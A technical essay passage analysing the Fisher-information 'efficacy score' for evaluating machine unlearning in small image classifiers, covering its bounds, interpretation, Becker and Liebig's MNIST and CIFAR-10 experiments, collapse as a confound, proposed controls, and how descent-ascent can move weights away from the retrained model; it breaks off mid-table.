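The trace needs a separate gradient for every forgotten example, because each one has to be squared before the sum. Becker and Liebig prove a bound that avoids this. If the forget set has $N$ examples, then for any weight the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{n,i}\right)^2 \le N\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{n,i}^2.$$

Dividing by $N^2$ and summing over the weights gives

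$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2 = \sum_i\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n g_{n,i}\right)^2 \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_n g_{n,i}^2 = i(\theta; D_f),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average cross-entropy loss on the forget set. The efficacy score is therefore at most $1/\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2$. An evaluator still has to run every example through the network, but can then average the losses and compute a single gradient. For a forget set of 100 images, that replaces 100 gradient computations with one.

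The looseness of the bound depends on how much the gradients vary between examples. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) decomposes the trace into the squared length of the average gradient plus the total variance of the individual gradients. The two sides of the inequality are therefore equal only if all the examples have the same gradient. Suppose the toy model is at 3 and the forget set is the numbers 2 and 4. The gradients are 2 and −2, so the trace is 4 and the efficacy score is 0.25. But the average gradient is zero, so the bound is infinite and therefore useless.

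In Becker and Liebig's experiment the bound was about ten times as large as the score, but it put the different forget-set sizes in the same order. Researchers in continual learning, who train networks on one task after another, often use a similar shortcut, computing one gradient per batch instead of one per example. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, tested it in a method that penalises changes to weights with high Fisher information. On a task with handwritten digits, training took 100 seconds with one gradient per example, 58 with one per batch of 128, and 53 without the Fisher calculation. The best accuracy was practically the same, but the penalty needed a multiplier orders of magnitude larger than with exactly calculated Fisher information, so the shortcut's values can't be substituted for exact ones. Van de Ven recommends saving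 time by using fewer examples instead. An evaluator with a large forget set could likewise compute the efficacy score on a random sample.

Becker and Liebig claim that their metric takes little compute, has an interpretation in information theory, and fits the intuition that forgetting makes one less certain. They add that it doesn't require training an attack model, as membership inference does, and above all that it needs no retrained model. This matters in practice because an owner who had a retrained model could use it and would have no reason to evaluate an approximation. The evaluator does need the weights and the forget set, so an outside auditor who can only query the model can't compute the metric.

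### What the score registers in a classifier

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_{10}$. The derivative of the right class's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p_y$. With respect to any other class's logit it is $-p_j$. The squared gradient with respect to the logits is therefore

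$$(1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{j\ne y}p_j^2.$$

Suppose the model gives one class 99% and divides the last 1% evenly among the other nine. If the 99% is on the right class, the sum is $0.01^2 + 9\times(0.01/9)^2$, or about 0.0001. For an untrained network that gives every class 10%, the sum is $0.9^2 + 9\times0.1^2 = 0.90$. If the 99% is on a wrong class, the first term is almost 1 and the wrong class adds $0.99^2$, for a total of about 1.98. The table includes two intermediate cases, which are plausible for a retrained model that correctly classifies an image it wasn't trained on.

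| Output on a forgotten image | Squared gradient | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 99% on the right class | 0.0001 | 9,000 |
| 90% on the right class | 0.011 | 90 |
| 60% on the right class | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 10% on every class | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 99% on a wrong class | 1.98 | 0.5 |

An original model usually belongs in the first row. A method that approaches the retrained model moves towards the second or third row, depending on how well a model can learn to recognise the image from the retained data. A method that returns to the initial model moves towards the fourth. The initial model's value is lower than the retrained model's, so a method can get a better score than retraining by destroying more of what the network learned.

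A model that is confidently wrong gets the lowest efficacy score. Becker and Liebig warn that failing to remove information may cause a "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Yet confident errors are likely to draw attention to forgotten images, since a retrained model would rarely make them.

Because the score averages the squared gradients before inverting them, a few examples can dominate it. If 100 forgotten images all match the first row of the table and one of them changes to match the last row, the average squared gradient rises to about 0.02 and its inverse falls from 9,000 to about 50, even though the model is still 99% sure of the right answer on the other 99 images.

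Measured scores may differ from these illustrative figures because the full score uses gradients with respect to the weights, so it also depends on how strongly the logits respond to each weight. If $h$ is the list of activations entering the last layer, that layer's contribution to the trace is the squared logit gradient multiplied by $1+\|h\|^2$. Doubling large activations therefore roughly quadruples the contribution, even if the model's errors stay the same. Trained and untrained networks can have very different activations, so the ratio between their scores may be far from the ratio in the table.

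A model's output can become more or less sensitive to its weights even if every prediction stays the same. Suppose a small network multiplies its input by $b$, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by $a$. With an input of 1 and $a=b=1$, the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the two weights add up to 2. With $b=10$ and $a=0.1$, the network gives the same output as before for every input, but the squared derivatives at an input of 1 add up to about 100. The trace is then about 50 times as large, and the efficacy score is about 50 times lower. Becker and Liebig's network uses the same kind of unit (a ReLU), so it could be rescaled in the same way. This means no fixed threshold for successful forgetting could apply to all networks. Comparisons make more sense between models that started from the same original, although an algorithm that changes the scale of the weights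 could still affect the result.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* that the efficacy score measures uncertainty in the parameters and doesn't directly address how confident the predictions are after unlearning. The logit example qualifies this objection, because confidence does affect the score. But the score multiplies confidence by the sensitivity to the weights, so the two factors can't be separated from the final number alone.

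### Information and uncertainty

Becker and Liebig interpret the trace in three ways: as how much information the parameters carry about the dataset, as how much the parameters can vary while describing the dataset equally well, and as the parameters' epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. They argue that unlearning should reduce the information about the forget set and increase the uncertainty, but a trace that measured both would have to fall and rise at once. The efficacy score is the reciprocal of the trace, so it falls as the trace rises. Since a lower score is supposed to be better, in practice they chose the uncertainty interpretation.

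Statistics normally connects Fisher information and uncertainty the other way round, because more Fisher information means that the data determine the parameter more precisely. The Cramér–Rao bound states that the variance of an unbiased estimate is at least one divided by the Fisher information. For $n$ tosses of a fair coin, the Fisher information about the probability of heads is $4n$. Going from 100 tosses to 10,000 raises it from 400 to 40,000 and lowers the standard error of the estimate from 0.05 to 0.005.

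Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), whom Becker and Liebig cite for their interpretation, make the same connection in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They explain that a sharply peaked likelihood makes the learner relatively sure of the true model, while a flat one leaves many parameter values almost equally plausible. They suggest summarizing the uncertainty by the trace of the inverse Fisher information matrix, whereas the efficacy score is the inverse of the trace. If two weights have Fisher information of 1 and 100, the trace of the inverse is 1.01, and the inverse of the trace is about 0.01. Both quantities fall when the Fisher information of every weight rises, so on the standard view a low efficacy score would indicate low uncertainty.

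The second interpretation has the same problem. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the predictions diverge from the old ones in proportion to $\delta^{\top}F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017, *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*). The larger $F$ is, the less the weights can change before the predictions change noticeably.

Treating the trace as information has better support, but it implies that successful forgetting should raise the efficacy score. Achille and colleagues describe Fisher information as a measure of how much information about the training data the model contains. When they trained networks on blurred photographs, the trace stayed higher than in normal training, which they attribute to the networks having to memorise labels case by case. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) reports that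 networks trained on fewer of CIFAR-10's ten classes ended with less Fisher information. By analogy, removing a class should lower the trace, but the analogy is imperfect because these experiments did not isolate a forget set. The trace also depends on more than the amount of data. It rose and then fell during a single training run in Achille and colleagues' experiments, and the 2019 paper found much lower values in networks trained with smaller batches.

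Becker and Liebig's use of true labels helps explain the confusion. Fisher information averages over the labels the model would predict, whereas their formula uses the true ones. Machine-learning researchers often call this second version the "empirical Fisher". In *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, which Becker and Liebig cite for their approximation, Martens (2014) warns that it differs from the usual Fisher information in subtle but very important ways. Kunstner and colleagues point out that, despite its name, it is not an estimate of the Fisher information, because the labels don't come from the model's distribution. If a network fits its training data perfectly, the squared gradients at the true labels go to zero, while the Fisher information generally does not.

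The ten-class example makes the difference concrete. From the formula that Kirsch and Gal give for softmax outputs, the trace of the true Fisher information with respect to the logits is

$$1 - \sum_j p_j^2.$$

This is about 0.02 for a model that is 99% sure of the right class, 0.90 for uniform outputs, and again about 0.02 for a model that is 99% sure of a wrong class. The formula doesn't include the true label, so it can't distinguish a confident correct prediction from a confident wrong one. Becker and Liebig's version gives 0.0001, 0.90 and 1.98 for the same three cases, because it measures how badly the model fits the label and how strongly the fit depends on the weights. This description explains the score's behaviour better than calling it a measure of information or uncertainty. A model that has forgotten an example should usually fit it less well, so a larger trace is reasonable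 evidence of *some* forgetting.

A more favourable view of the uncertainty interpretation is possible. Kirsch and Gal study how much a model would learn from the labels of new examples, and derive an approximate upper limit,

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \operatorname{tr}\big(F_x H^{-1}\big),$$

where $F_x$ is the Fisher information for a new example and $H$ measures how firmly the existing training data fix the weights. On this view, a large trace on the forget set would mean that the model has a lot to learn from it again, as one might hope after unlearning. But the efficacy score leaves out $H$ and uses true labels, so the result doesn't carry over directly. An untrained model also has the most to learn, which would still favour returning to the initial state.

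Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) briefly dismiss the efficacy score in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* because its experimental results were inconsistent with theoretical intuition. The criticism is fair, but the theory supported two conflicting predictions even before the experiment.

### A score without a target

In Becker and Liebig's formula, the optimal score is zero. They expect that even retraining will usually not get close to zero, because a retrained model can still generalise from the remaining data, and they concede that the actual optimum is hard to determine. They still consider the score useful for comparing algorithms, since a lower value means more uncertainty about the forget set.

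This defence works only if more is always better. If the goal is to match retraining, the right target is the retrained model's score, but computing that score requires the retrained model, which the metric was supposed to make unnecessary. Without a target, an evaluator who sees the score fall from 9,000 to 1 cannot tell whether the algorithm stopped too early, at the right point or too late.

A damaged model can therefore score well. After Amnesiac Unlearning of the whole class, Becker and Liebig's networks classified only 13% of the retain set correctly, where guessing would get about 10%, yet they had better efficacy scores than the original models. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (Xu, 2024) lists this as the metric's drawback and recommends checking accuracy to confirm that the model has not shifted too much. Accuracy on the retain set,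 which Becker and Liebig want evaluators to report separately, would reveal the damage in this case.

The efficacy score would not catch a model that performs well and only appears to have forgotten. Jeon and colleagues built one by freezing every layer of an image classifier except the last, then training the last layer to copy the original outputs with the forgotten class removed. This took 6.2 seconds, and the model's result on a membership inference attack was closer to a retrained model's than that of any of the five unlearning methods they compared it with. They didn't compute its efficacy score, but the logit formula gives a limit. When the model assigns almost no probability to the right class, the squared logit gradient is at least about 1, and the last layer alone then keeps the efficacy score at about 1 or below. That would count as successful forgetting, even though the frozen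 layers still compute the same features of the forgotten class as before.

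## The experiment behind the argument for several metrics

Becker and Liebig tested the efficacy score on small, fully connected networks. They trained 20 networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 20 on the photographs of CIFAR-10, with only 100 training images per class. Then they chose one class and made each network forget 1, 10, 25, 50, 80 or all 100 of that class's images, using retraining, Fisher Forgetting or Amnesiac Unlearning.

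The researchers hypothesized that forgetting always lowers the score on the forget set, and that a lower score always means a weaker membership inference attack. As a baseline, they ran 240 attacks on the original models, enough for one on each of the 40 networks at each of the six forget-set sizes. They also attacked the unlearned models, and measured an attack's strength by the average probability it gave that a forgotten image had been in the training data. They reasoned that an attack should do no better after unlearning than before, since otherwise the procedure would have exposed information.

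### What happened to accuracy, scores and attacks

The original MNIST networks correctly classified all their training images and 87% of the test images. The table gives average accuracy after unlearning on MNIST.

| Images forgotten | Retraining: retain / forget set | Amnesiac Unlearning: retain / forget set | Fisher Forgetting: retain / forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 60% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
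| 10 | 100% / 100% | 19% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| 25 | 100% / 96% | 16% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| 50 | 100% / 89% | 11% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| 80 | 100% / 57% | 12% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| 100 | 100% / 0% | 13% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

Ordinary training raised the efficacy score on the chosen class, as expected, because the score is high when the model fits the labels closely. Retraining without some of the class lowered the score, and it fell further as Becker and Liebig left out more images. Attacks weakened at the same time. Both hypotheses therefore held for retraining, and Becker and Liebig report that they also held for Fisher Forgetting.

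With Amnesiac Unlearning, by contrast, the score was below the original model's for a forget set of ten images, but it rose with each larger forget set and approached the initial model's. Attacks kept getting weaker, so within this method a *higher* score went with a weaker attack.

Even when the networks had forgotten the whole class, their scores were still below the original network's. Becker and Liebig nevertheless rejected the hypothesis that forgetting always lowers the score, because a later request can raise it. Under Amnesiac Unlearning, successive requests have the same result as a single large one, so an owner who removed ten images and later the other 90 would see the score fall after the first request and rise after the second.

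Forgetting a single image was an exception for every method. The score barely changed, and under Amnesiac Unlearning it sometimes rose above the original model's. Scores for single images also ranged from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{13}$, so Becker and Liebig left these cases out of their main plots. The range is so wide partly because a single image leaves nothing to average. The lowest values also suggest that the score depends heavily on things other than the predictions. A score of $10^{-7}$ means a squared gradient of ten million, but the squared gradient with respect to a classifier's logits cannot exceed 2. The remaining factor of at least five million must come from how sensitive the logits are to the weights.

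The original models' scores varied little with the size of the forget set once it contained more than one image, so a larger sample alone does not explain the rise for larger forget sets.

The CIFAR-10 results add little. The original networks classified only about 55% of the retain set and 26% of the test images correctly. Amnesiac Unlearning reduced accuracy on the retain set to 10–11% for requests of every size, even a single image. Retraining was erratic too, and networks retrained without the whole class classified just 24% of the retain set correctly. Becker and Liebig put these results in an appendix and based their argument on MNIST.

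### From the reversed pattern to several metrics

Their argument has four steps:

1. As the forget set grew, the score fell under retraining and Fisher Forgetting but rose under Amnesiac Unlearning.
2. Retraining and Fisher Forgetting both aim at a retrained model, whereas Amnesiac Unlearning moves the model towards its initial state.
3. The methods therefore change the parameters in fundamentally different directions, and this is the crucial difference behind the reversed pattern.
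4. Evaluators might therefore need several metrics, depending on how an algorithm removes information.

The last step is rightly tentative. If a score gives misleading results for one kind of method, evaluators could use a second score for that method or look for a better score that works for both kinds. The third step matters more, because the case for choosing metrics by direction depends on direction being the cause.

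Becker and Liebig inferred, rather than measured, the direction in which the weights moved. They relied on the methods' formulas and on the scores, which approached the initial model's under Amnesiac Unlearning. The scores are weak evidence because very different networks can have the same score. The formula is better evidence, at least for large requests. Forgetting the whole class undoes about 97% of the updates, so the weights must end up fairly close to where they started. Forgetting ten images undoes only about 28%, and it is much less clear how close that leaves a network to its initial state.

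The accuracies also suggest that these networks did not behave quite like untrained ones. A network that guesses at random among ten classes gets about a tenth of the forgotten images right, but from ten images upward the MNIST networks averaged 0%. Chance could explain this if each network predicted a single class for every image, since 20 such networks would all miss the forgotten class about one time in eight. But CIFAR-10 shows the same zeros, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The choice of updates is a more plausible cause. When the request covers the whole class, the only updates left come from batches that contained none of its images, and training on those batches pushes the output for that class down. So the networks may have been close to their initial weights and still been biased against the forgotten class.

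The comparison also included only one method on the "initial model" side, Amnesiac Unlearning, so something else peculiar to that method could have caused the reversal.

### Collapse as a rival explanation

After Amnesiac Unlearning was used to make the networks forget ten or more images, they classified only 11–19% of the retain set correctly, about as well as a network that always gives the same answer. The experiment may therefore have compared working networks with broken ones, whichever way their weights had moved.

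As a network collapses, the score's formula alone could produce both the fall and the rise. In the earlier ten-class example, a confidently wrong network scored even lower than an untrained one. If an owner takes back 28% of the updates, the weights are still large but no longer fit together, and the network may make confident mistakes. If the owner takes back 97%, the weights return to nearly their small starting values and the outputs become more even. The score would then drop sharply at first and later climb towards the initial model's score, the order Becker and Liebig found. The networks' predicted probabilities on the forget set could confirm this account, but accuracy can't, because it counts a confident mistake and an unsure one the same.

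This doesn't rule out direction as the explanation. A network that returns to its initial weights will perform at chance, so movement towards the initial model and collapse occurred together in this experiment. Evaluators need to know which family an algorithm belongs to if direction is the cause, but if collapse is the cause, they need only check that the model still works before they look at its score.

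The steadily weakening attacks in Becker and Liebig's experiment are not independent evidence of more forgetting either. The attacks look for confident, accurate predictions, and a damaged network makes few of them. When Graves and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-100 network, they correctly identified 97% of the targeted training examples before unlearning and none immediately after Amnesiac Unlearning, before any repair. Either forgetting or damage could explain that drop.

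Later work shows that collapse can reverse a metric's ranking even when the methods stay the same. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) applied six methods to models that answer questions about images. They produced 234 unlearned models using three learning rates, which set the size of each update. They called a model healthy if it answered at least 70% of the retained questions correctly, and collapsed otherwise. They also measured how far each model's accuracies on the forget and retain sets were from those of a retrained model.

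For LLaVA, one of the models they tested, the researchers ranked the six methods by low accuracy on the forget set, which many papers treat as good forgetting, and by closeness to the retrained model's accuracies. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. At the lowest learning rate, tau was 0.87 on one set of questions and 0.96 on the other. At the highest, where most methods had sharply reduced retained accuracy, tau was −1.00 and −0.87, so ranking by low forget-set accuracy tended to favour the models furthest from the retrained one.

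The parallel with Becker and Liebig's result is imperfect. Khan and colleagues tested forget-set accuracy rather than the efficacy score, and their measure of closeness includes retained accuracy, so a collapsed model is far from the target almost by definition. Collapse also doesn't explain all the misleading results they found. When they measured closeness by the models' internal activations, lower forget-set accuracy went with greater distance from the retrained model even among models that had not collapsed. Still, their study makes it hard to treat a reversed ranking as evidence of direction unless the models still work.

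By their 70% standard, Amnesiac Unlearning failed on MNIST at every size, since retained accuracy averaged only 60% even when one image was removed. The same standard would exclude Becker and Liebig's *original* CIFAR-10 networks. Comparing each unlearned network's retained accuracy with that of its original would make more sense for an experiment like theirs.

### How much support the other two methods give the metric

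Fisher Forgetting has the opposite problem. Its average accuracies on MNIST were identical to the original model's at every size, including 100% on the images it was supposed to forget, a result Becker and Liebig call undesirable. Golatkar and colleagues' results showed that the method can do more, but here it left the networks almost unchanged.

That makes Fisher Forgetting a poor test of whether the score detects forgetting. Becker and Liebig also give two descriptions of its scores that are hard to reconcile. They first state that the score kept decreasing as the networks forgot more, under both Fisher Forgetting and retraining, but later that Fisher Forgetting lowered the score only slightly, regardless of the share forgotten. If the later description is right, the results for Fisher Forgetting don't contradict the hypotheses, but they don't support them much either. The method is more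 useful as a do-nothing baseline, and Khan and colleagues deliberately include a baseline of that kind in their study.

Most of the support for the metric therefore comes from retraining, the procedure that the metric is meant to make unnecessary. Even with retraining, much of the fall in the score coincided with a fall in accuracy on the forgotten images, which is simpler to measure. As the forget set grew from ten images to the whole class, retrained networks went from classifying all the forgotten images correctly to classifying none of them correctly. The score rises when a network fits the true labels well, so it was almost certain to drop.

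When the request was to forget ten images, the retrained networks still classified them correctly, so their accuracy on them matched the original network's. The efficacy score was lower, though, probably because the retrained networks were less confident about images they had not trained on. This is the experiment's best evidence that the score can register something accuracy misses.

Khan and colleagues propose a check that shows how little forgetting some of the other comparisons could measure. Before evaluating unlearning, they require the original model's accuracy on the forget set to exceed the retrained model's by at least 15 percentage points. If the gap is smaller, the original model had memorised too little for a test of forgetting to measure. On MNIST the gap was zero for one image and for ten images, 4 points for 25 images, 11 points for 50, 43 points for 80, and 100 points for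 the whole class, so only the two largest requests pass. On CIFAR-10 every request for ten or more images passes. But they also require the two models' accuracies on the retained data to be within 3 points of each other, and only the requests for ten and 50 images meet both conditions. They chose these thresholds for accuracy on about 100 questions. A score that responds to confidence could work with smaller gaps, as the ten-image case suggests.

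### The authors' assessment and the survey they announced

Becker and Liebig rejected both of their hypotheses, although most of the results agreed with them, and called their metric a first step towards more general ones. They planned to study it further for algorithms that aim to produce a model close to a retrained one, where they considered the results promising, and to look for a connection to certified removal. They also announced a larger survey of unlearning evaluation that would group algorithms by how and in which direction they update the parameters. With several methods in each group, it could have shown whether the reversal depends on the direction of the update or is specific to Amnesiac Unlearning.

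The survey does not seem to have appeared. Becker's archived page at TU Dortmund lists one paper from 2022 and a thesis from 2018. The bibliography *Alexander Becker*, which runs to 2024 and includes publications by other people of the same name, contains no later work on evaluating unlearning. The 2022 paper, *Certified Data Removal in Sum-Product Networks* (Becker and Liebig, 2022), is a different project that presents an algorithm for removing single data points from a type of probabilistic model. Other researchers have published surveys, but *Machine Unlearning* (2023), for example, classifies methods by rationale and strategy rather than by where they move the weights. A survey published after 2024 might not appear in either publication list.

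### Controls that could separate direction from collapse

An obvious control would be to repair each network after Amnesiac Unlearning by training it on the retain set until its accuracy there matched a retrained network's, and then to recompute its efficacy score on the forget set. If collapse caused the reversal, the repaired networks' scores should fall as the forget set grows, as the retrained networks' scores did. If the reversal persisted after the repair, collapse could not explain it.

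Graves and colleagues, who invented the method, describe repair as part of it. In one test on CIFAR-100, they undid about 6% of the batches. Accuracy on the other data dropped at first and recovered after a little training. They also tried to reconstruct a typical image of a forgotten digit from a network's gradients. Right after the subtraction, the reconstructions still hinted at the digit's general shape, but after five to ten epochs of training without that digit they were almost unrecognisable. Besides restoring accuracy, repair may therefore also remove information that the subtraction left behind. An experiment would need to score the networks at several points during the repair to see whether the score follows the recovery in accuracy or the loss of that information.

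High accuracy on the retain set would not prove that the repair had worked. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRUNE*, applied Amnesiac Unlearning with recovery training to networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images. When the networks forgot 100 to 300 randomly chosen images, accuracy on the retain set dropped by about one point at most, but test accuracy dropped by 10 to 12 points. Accuracy on the forgotten images dropped by 94 to 98 points, compared with 1 to 2.5 points for retraining. A network that had only lost its information about those images should recognise them about as well as new ones. These networks got most new images right and almost all the forgotten ones wrong, so something in the procedure had apparently trained them to misclassify the forgotten images, which would probably give them excellent efficacy scores.

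*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that, for an idealised version of unlearning with random labels, fine-tuning on all the retained data can restore agreement with a retrained model on those data. This does not guarantee agreement on other, nearby inputs. Amnesiac Unlearning works differently, but the result is a good reason to test repaired networks on new images of the forgotten class as well.

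A more basic limitation of repair is that, after a large request, training the network on the retain set is nearly the same as retraining, because a network that has lost 97% of its updates is close to its initial weights. Repair would reverse the collapse but also move the network away from its initial state, so a retraining-like score would be consistent with both explanations. Repair is a more informative control for requests of around ten images, where most of the original training remains.

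An experimenter could get around this by causing damage without moving towards the initial model. For example, they could shift the original weights partway towards the initial weights in one copy of the network and in a random direction in another, adjusting the distances until both copies have the same retained accuracy. The direction matters if their efficacy scores still differ; otherwise, the damage is enough to explain the score. Dolgova and colleagues used this kind of random-direction control to study internal features. In networks unlearned with a method called AMUN, replacing mismatched features with their counterparts from a retrained network made the speed of relearning more like a retrained network's, but substituting random directions did not.

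The stored updates allow another test that needs no extra training. For a request to remove ten images, the experimenter could undo as many updates as the request requires, but from batches that contained none of the ten, and compare the scores on those images with the scores after the actual removal. Similar scores would mean that the metric was responding to general damage rather than to the removal of particular data. The test works only for small requests, because a request to remove 25 images affects more than half of the batches and leaves too few unaffected ones.

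None of these controls shows how much the forget set still influences a network. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) propose a way to measure this in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*. They swap the labels of some training images between two classes, say 3s and 8s, so that the original model learns to confuse them, and then use the mislabelled images as the forget set. After unlearning, they count how often the model mistakes one of the two classes for the other. With ten classes, a model that guesses at random is wrong 90% of the time but makes this mistake only 10% of the time, so the count distinguishes a network that is merely broken from one that the bad labels still influence. If, in a rerun of Becker and Liebig's experiment, the confusion declined steadily as Amnesiac Unlearning removed more of the mislabelled images, while the efficacy score fell and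 then rose, the metric would be at fault rather than the unlearning method.

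## When an algorithm moves away from the retrained model

Becker and Liebig used each method's formula and aim to infer the direction in which it moves the weights. In a simple enough model, one can calculate the original, retrained and unlearned weights exactly, and these calculations show that the aim is a poor guide to the direction. On some problems, descent-ascent moves the weights away from the retrained model from the first step, even though it is meant to make the model worse on the forget set, as retraining usually does, while keeping it good on the retain set.

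### Three solutions on one coordinate

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier with labels of +1 and −1. The loss on an example $x$ with label $y$ is $e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle}$, which is small when the classifier is confidently right. (It stands in for the usual logistic loss, which is harder to solve.) Training on all the data minimises the average loss plus a penalty on large weights, whose strength is $\lambda$:

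$$\mathcal{L}_D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} e^{-y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Retraining minimises the same expression with $D_r$ in place of $D$. Descent-ascent also subtracts the average loss on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DA} = \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i \in D_r} e^{-y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle} - \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{i \in D_f} e^{-y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

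Two assumptions make exact solutions possible. First, each example has a non-zero value on only one coordinate, so the weights don't interact. Second, the label times that value is always 1, so all examples on a coordinate have the same loss, $e^{-w}$, where $w$ is now the weight for that coordinate. A forgotten example is therefore equivalent to a retained one on the same coordinate.

Suppose $n$ retained and $\alpha n$ forgotten examples lie on the coordinate. In the original training, the slope of the loss is zero when

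$$w e^{w} = \frac{(1+\alpha)n}{\lambda|D|}.$$

The Lambert W function solves equations of this form: $W(z)$ is the number $w$ for which $we^w = z$. For positive $z$ there is exactly one such number, and it grows with $z$. The original, retrained and descent-ascent weights are

$$w_D = W\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)n}{\lambda|D|}\right),\quad w_R = W\!\left(\frac{n}{\lambda|D_r|}\right),\quad w_{DA} = W\!\left(\frac{n}{\lambda}\left[\frac{1}{|D_r|}-\frac{\alpha}{|D_f|}\right]\right).$$

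Suppose a dataset has 80 retained and 20 forgotten examples, with $\lambda = 0.1$. If 40 of the retained examples and six of the forgotten ones lie on the coordinate, then $\alpha = 0.15$.

| Model | Input to $W$ | Weight | Distance from retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 40/(0.1 × 80) = 5 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Original | 46/(0.1 × 100) = 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.05 |
| Descent-ascent | (40/80 − 6/20)/0.1 = 2 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

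The original weight, 1.28, is about ten times closer to the retrained weight, 1.33, than the weight after descent-ascent, 0.85. Retraining raises the weight because the coordinate's share of the data rises from 46% to 50% once the forget set is removed. Descent-ascent lowers it because it subtracts the coordinate's 30% share of the forget set. Every step of descent-ascent moves the weight further from 1.33, so stopping early is still worse than leaving the weight unchanged. If training began at zero, descent-ascent has also moved the weight a third of the way back to the initial model. Becker and Liebig attributed movement in that direction to Amnesiac Unlearning, but descent-ascent is not designed to produce it.

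Many implementations alternate between ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that, with small steps, alternating is nearly the same procedure, except that the penalty applies twice in each round. In the example, the weight would settle at $W(1)$, about 0.57, even farther from the retrained value.

The efficacy score would not detect the problem. If the exponential loss stands in for the negative log-probability, the squared gradient on each of the six forgotten examples is $e^{-2w}$, and the score is $e^{2w}$. The score is then 14.2 for the retrained model, 12.9 for the original and 5.5 for descent-ascent. Since a lower score should be better, the metric ranks descent-ascent first and the retrained model last, which is the reverse of the correct order if the goal is to match retraining.

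The opposite-sides result holds for a range of forget-set sizes on the coordinate:

$$\frac{|D_f|^2}{|D_r|\,(|D|+|D_f|)} \le \alpha \le \frac{|D_f|}{|D_r|}.$$

In the example, this means forgetting between two and ten examples. With only one, the original weight is 1.22, descent-ascent gives 1.27 and retraining gives 1.33, so the algorithm moves the weight toward its retrained value. With ten, the original weight already equals the retrained weight, and descent-ascent takes it to exactly zero. With eleven, the descent-ascent loss has no minimum, and the weight falls for as long as the algorithm runs. All these cases use the same update rule and differ only in the make-up of the forget set.

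These conditions are special because real examples overlap partly. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also studied two groups of examples, $(1,\epsilon)$ and $(\epsilon,1)$, where $\epsilon$ sets the overlap between the retained group and the forgotten one. They could not solve this case exactly, but they derived bounds on the solutions and found numerically that descent-ascent is harmful over a range of overlaps. They acknowledge that their proofs don't rule out success with more complex models or methods.

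### How averaging the loss affects direction

The retrained weight exceeds the original one only because of how the formulas average the loss. Retraining divides by 80 examples instead of 100 while the penalty stays the same, so each remaining example counts for more. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) divides every loss by the size of the full dataset, even when retraining. The retrained weight in the example is then $W(4)$, or 1.20, below the original 1.28. Descent-ascent, with equal weight on every example, gives $W(3.4)$, or 1.11. It now moves towards the retrained model and then past it, ending slightly farther away than the original was, so stopping early would help in this case.

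Both conventions are acceptable. Dividing by 100 has the same effect as ordinary retraining with a penalty of 0.125 instead of 0.1. An owner who retrains with the original settings, averaging the loss over each batch and keeping the penalty unchanged, follows the convention of Mavrothalassitis and colleagues. Even in a one-weight problem, then, whether an algorithm moves towards or away from the retrained model depends on exactly how the owner would have retrained.

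Zhao and colleagues describe all three models with one objective, the retain loss minus $\rho$ times the forget loss. Setting $\rho = -1$ gives the original model and $\rho = 0$ the retrained one, while any positive $\rho$ gives descent-ascent. For linear regression they derive how far each solution's predictions are from the retrained model's. In the earlier toy model, with the numbers 2, 9 and 4 and the 9 to be forgotten, their formula reduces to

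$$w(\rho) = 3 - 6\cdot\frac{\rho/2}{1-\rho/2}.$$

The 6 is the retrained model's error on the forgotten number. The one-half in $\rho/2$ is that number's leverage, which measures how distinctive a forgotten example is compared with the retained data. The formula gives 5 for the original model, 3 for the retrained one and −3 for descent-ascent with $\rho = 1$. As $\rho$ approaches 2, the weight falls without limit. If the retrained model predicted the forgotten example perfectly, the 6 would be zero and ascent would do no harm.

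In a convex problem like this one, the best value of $\rho$ is zero, so the ascent term only shifts the solution. People add it because descent on the retain set barely changes a large network that already fits its data. Zhao and colleagues extend their formula to such networks with an approximation that works near the retrained model. But they found that a run starting from the original model can end at a different solution, where the approximation fails.

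### Damage that later fine-tuning cannot repair

In a convex problem, fine-tuning on the retain set eventually repairs a bad unlearning run, because there is only one minimum to return to. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues constructed a small non-convex problem in which this fine-tuning fails.

Their data lie at four points on a line, and a model with two parameters, which sees each number and its square, has to separate positive from negative examples:

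| Position | Label | Examples | After retraining | Effective number under descent-ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | negative | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | positive | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | negative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
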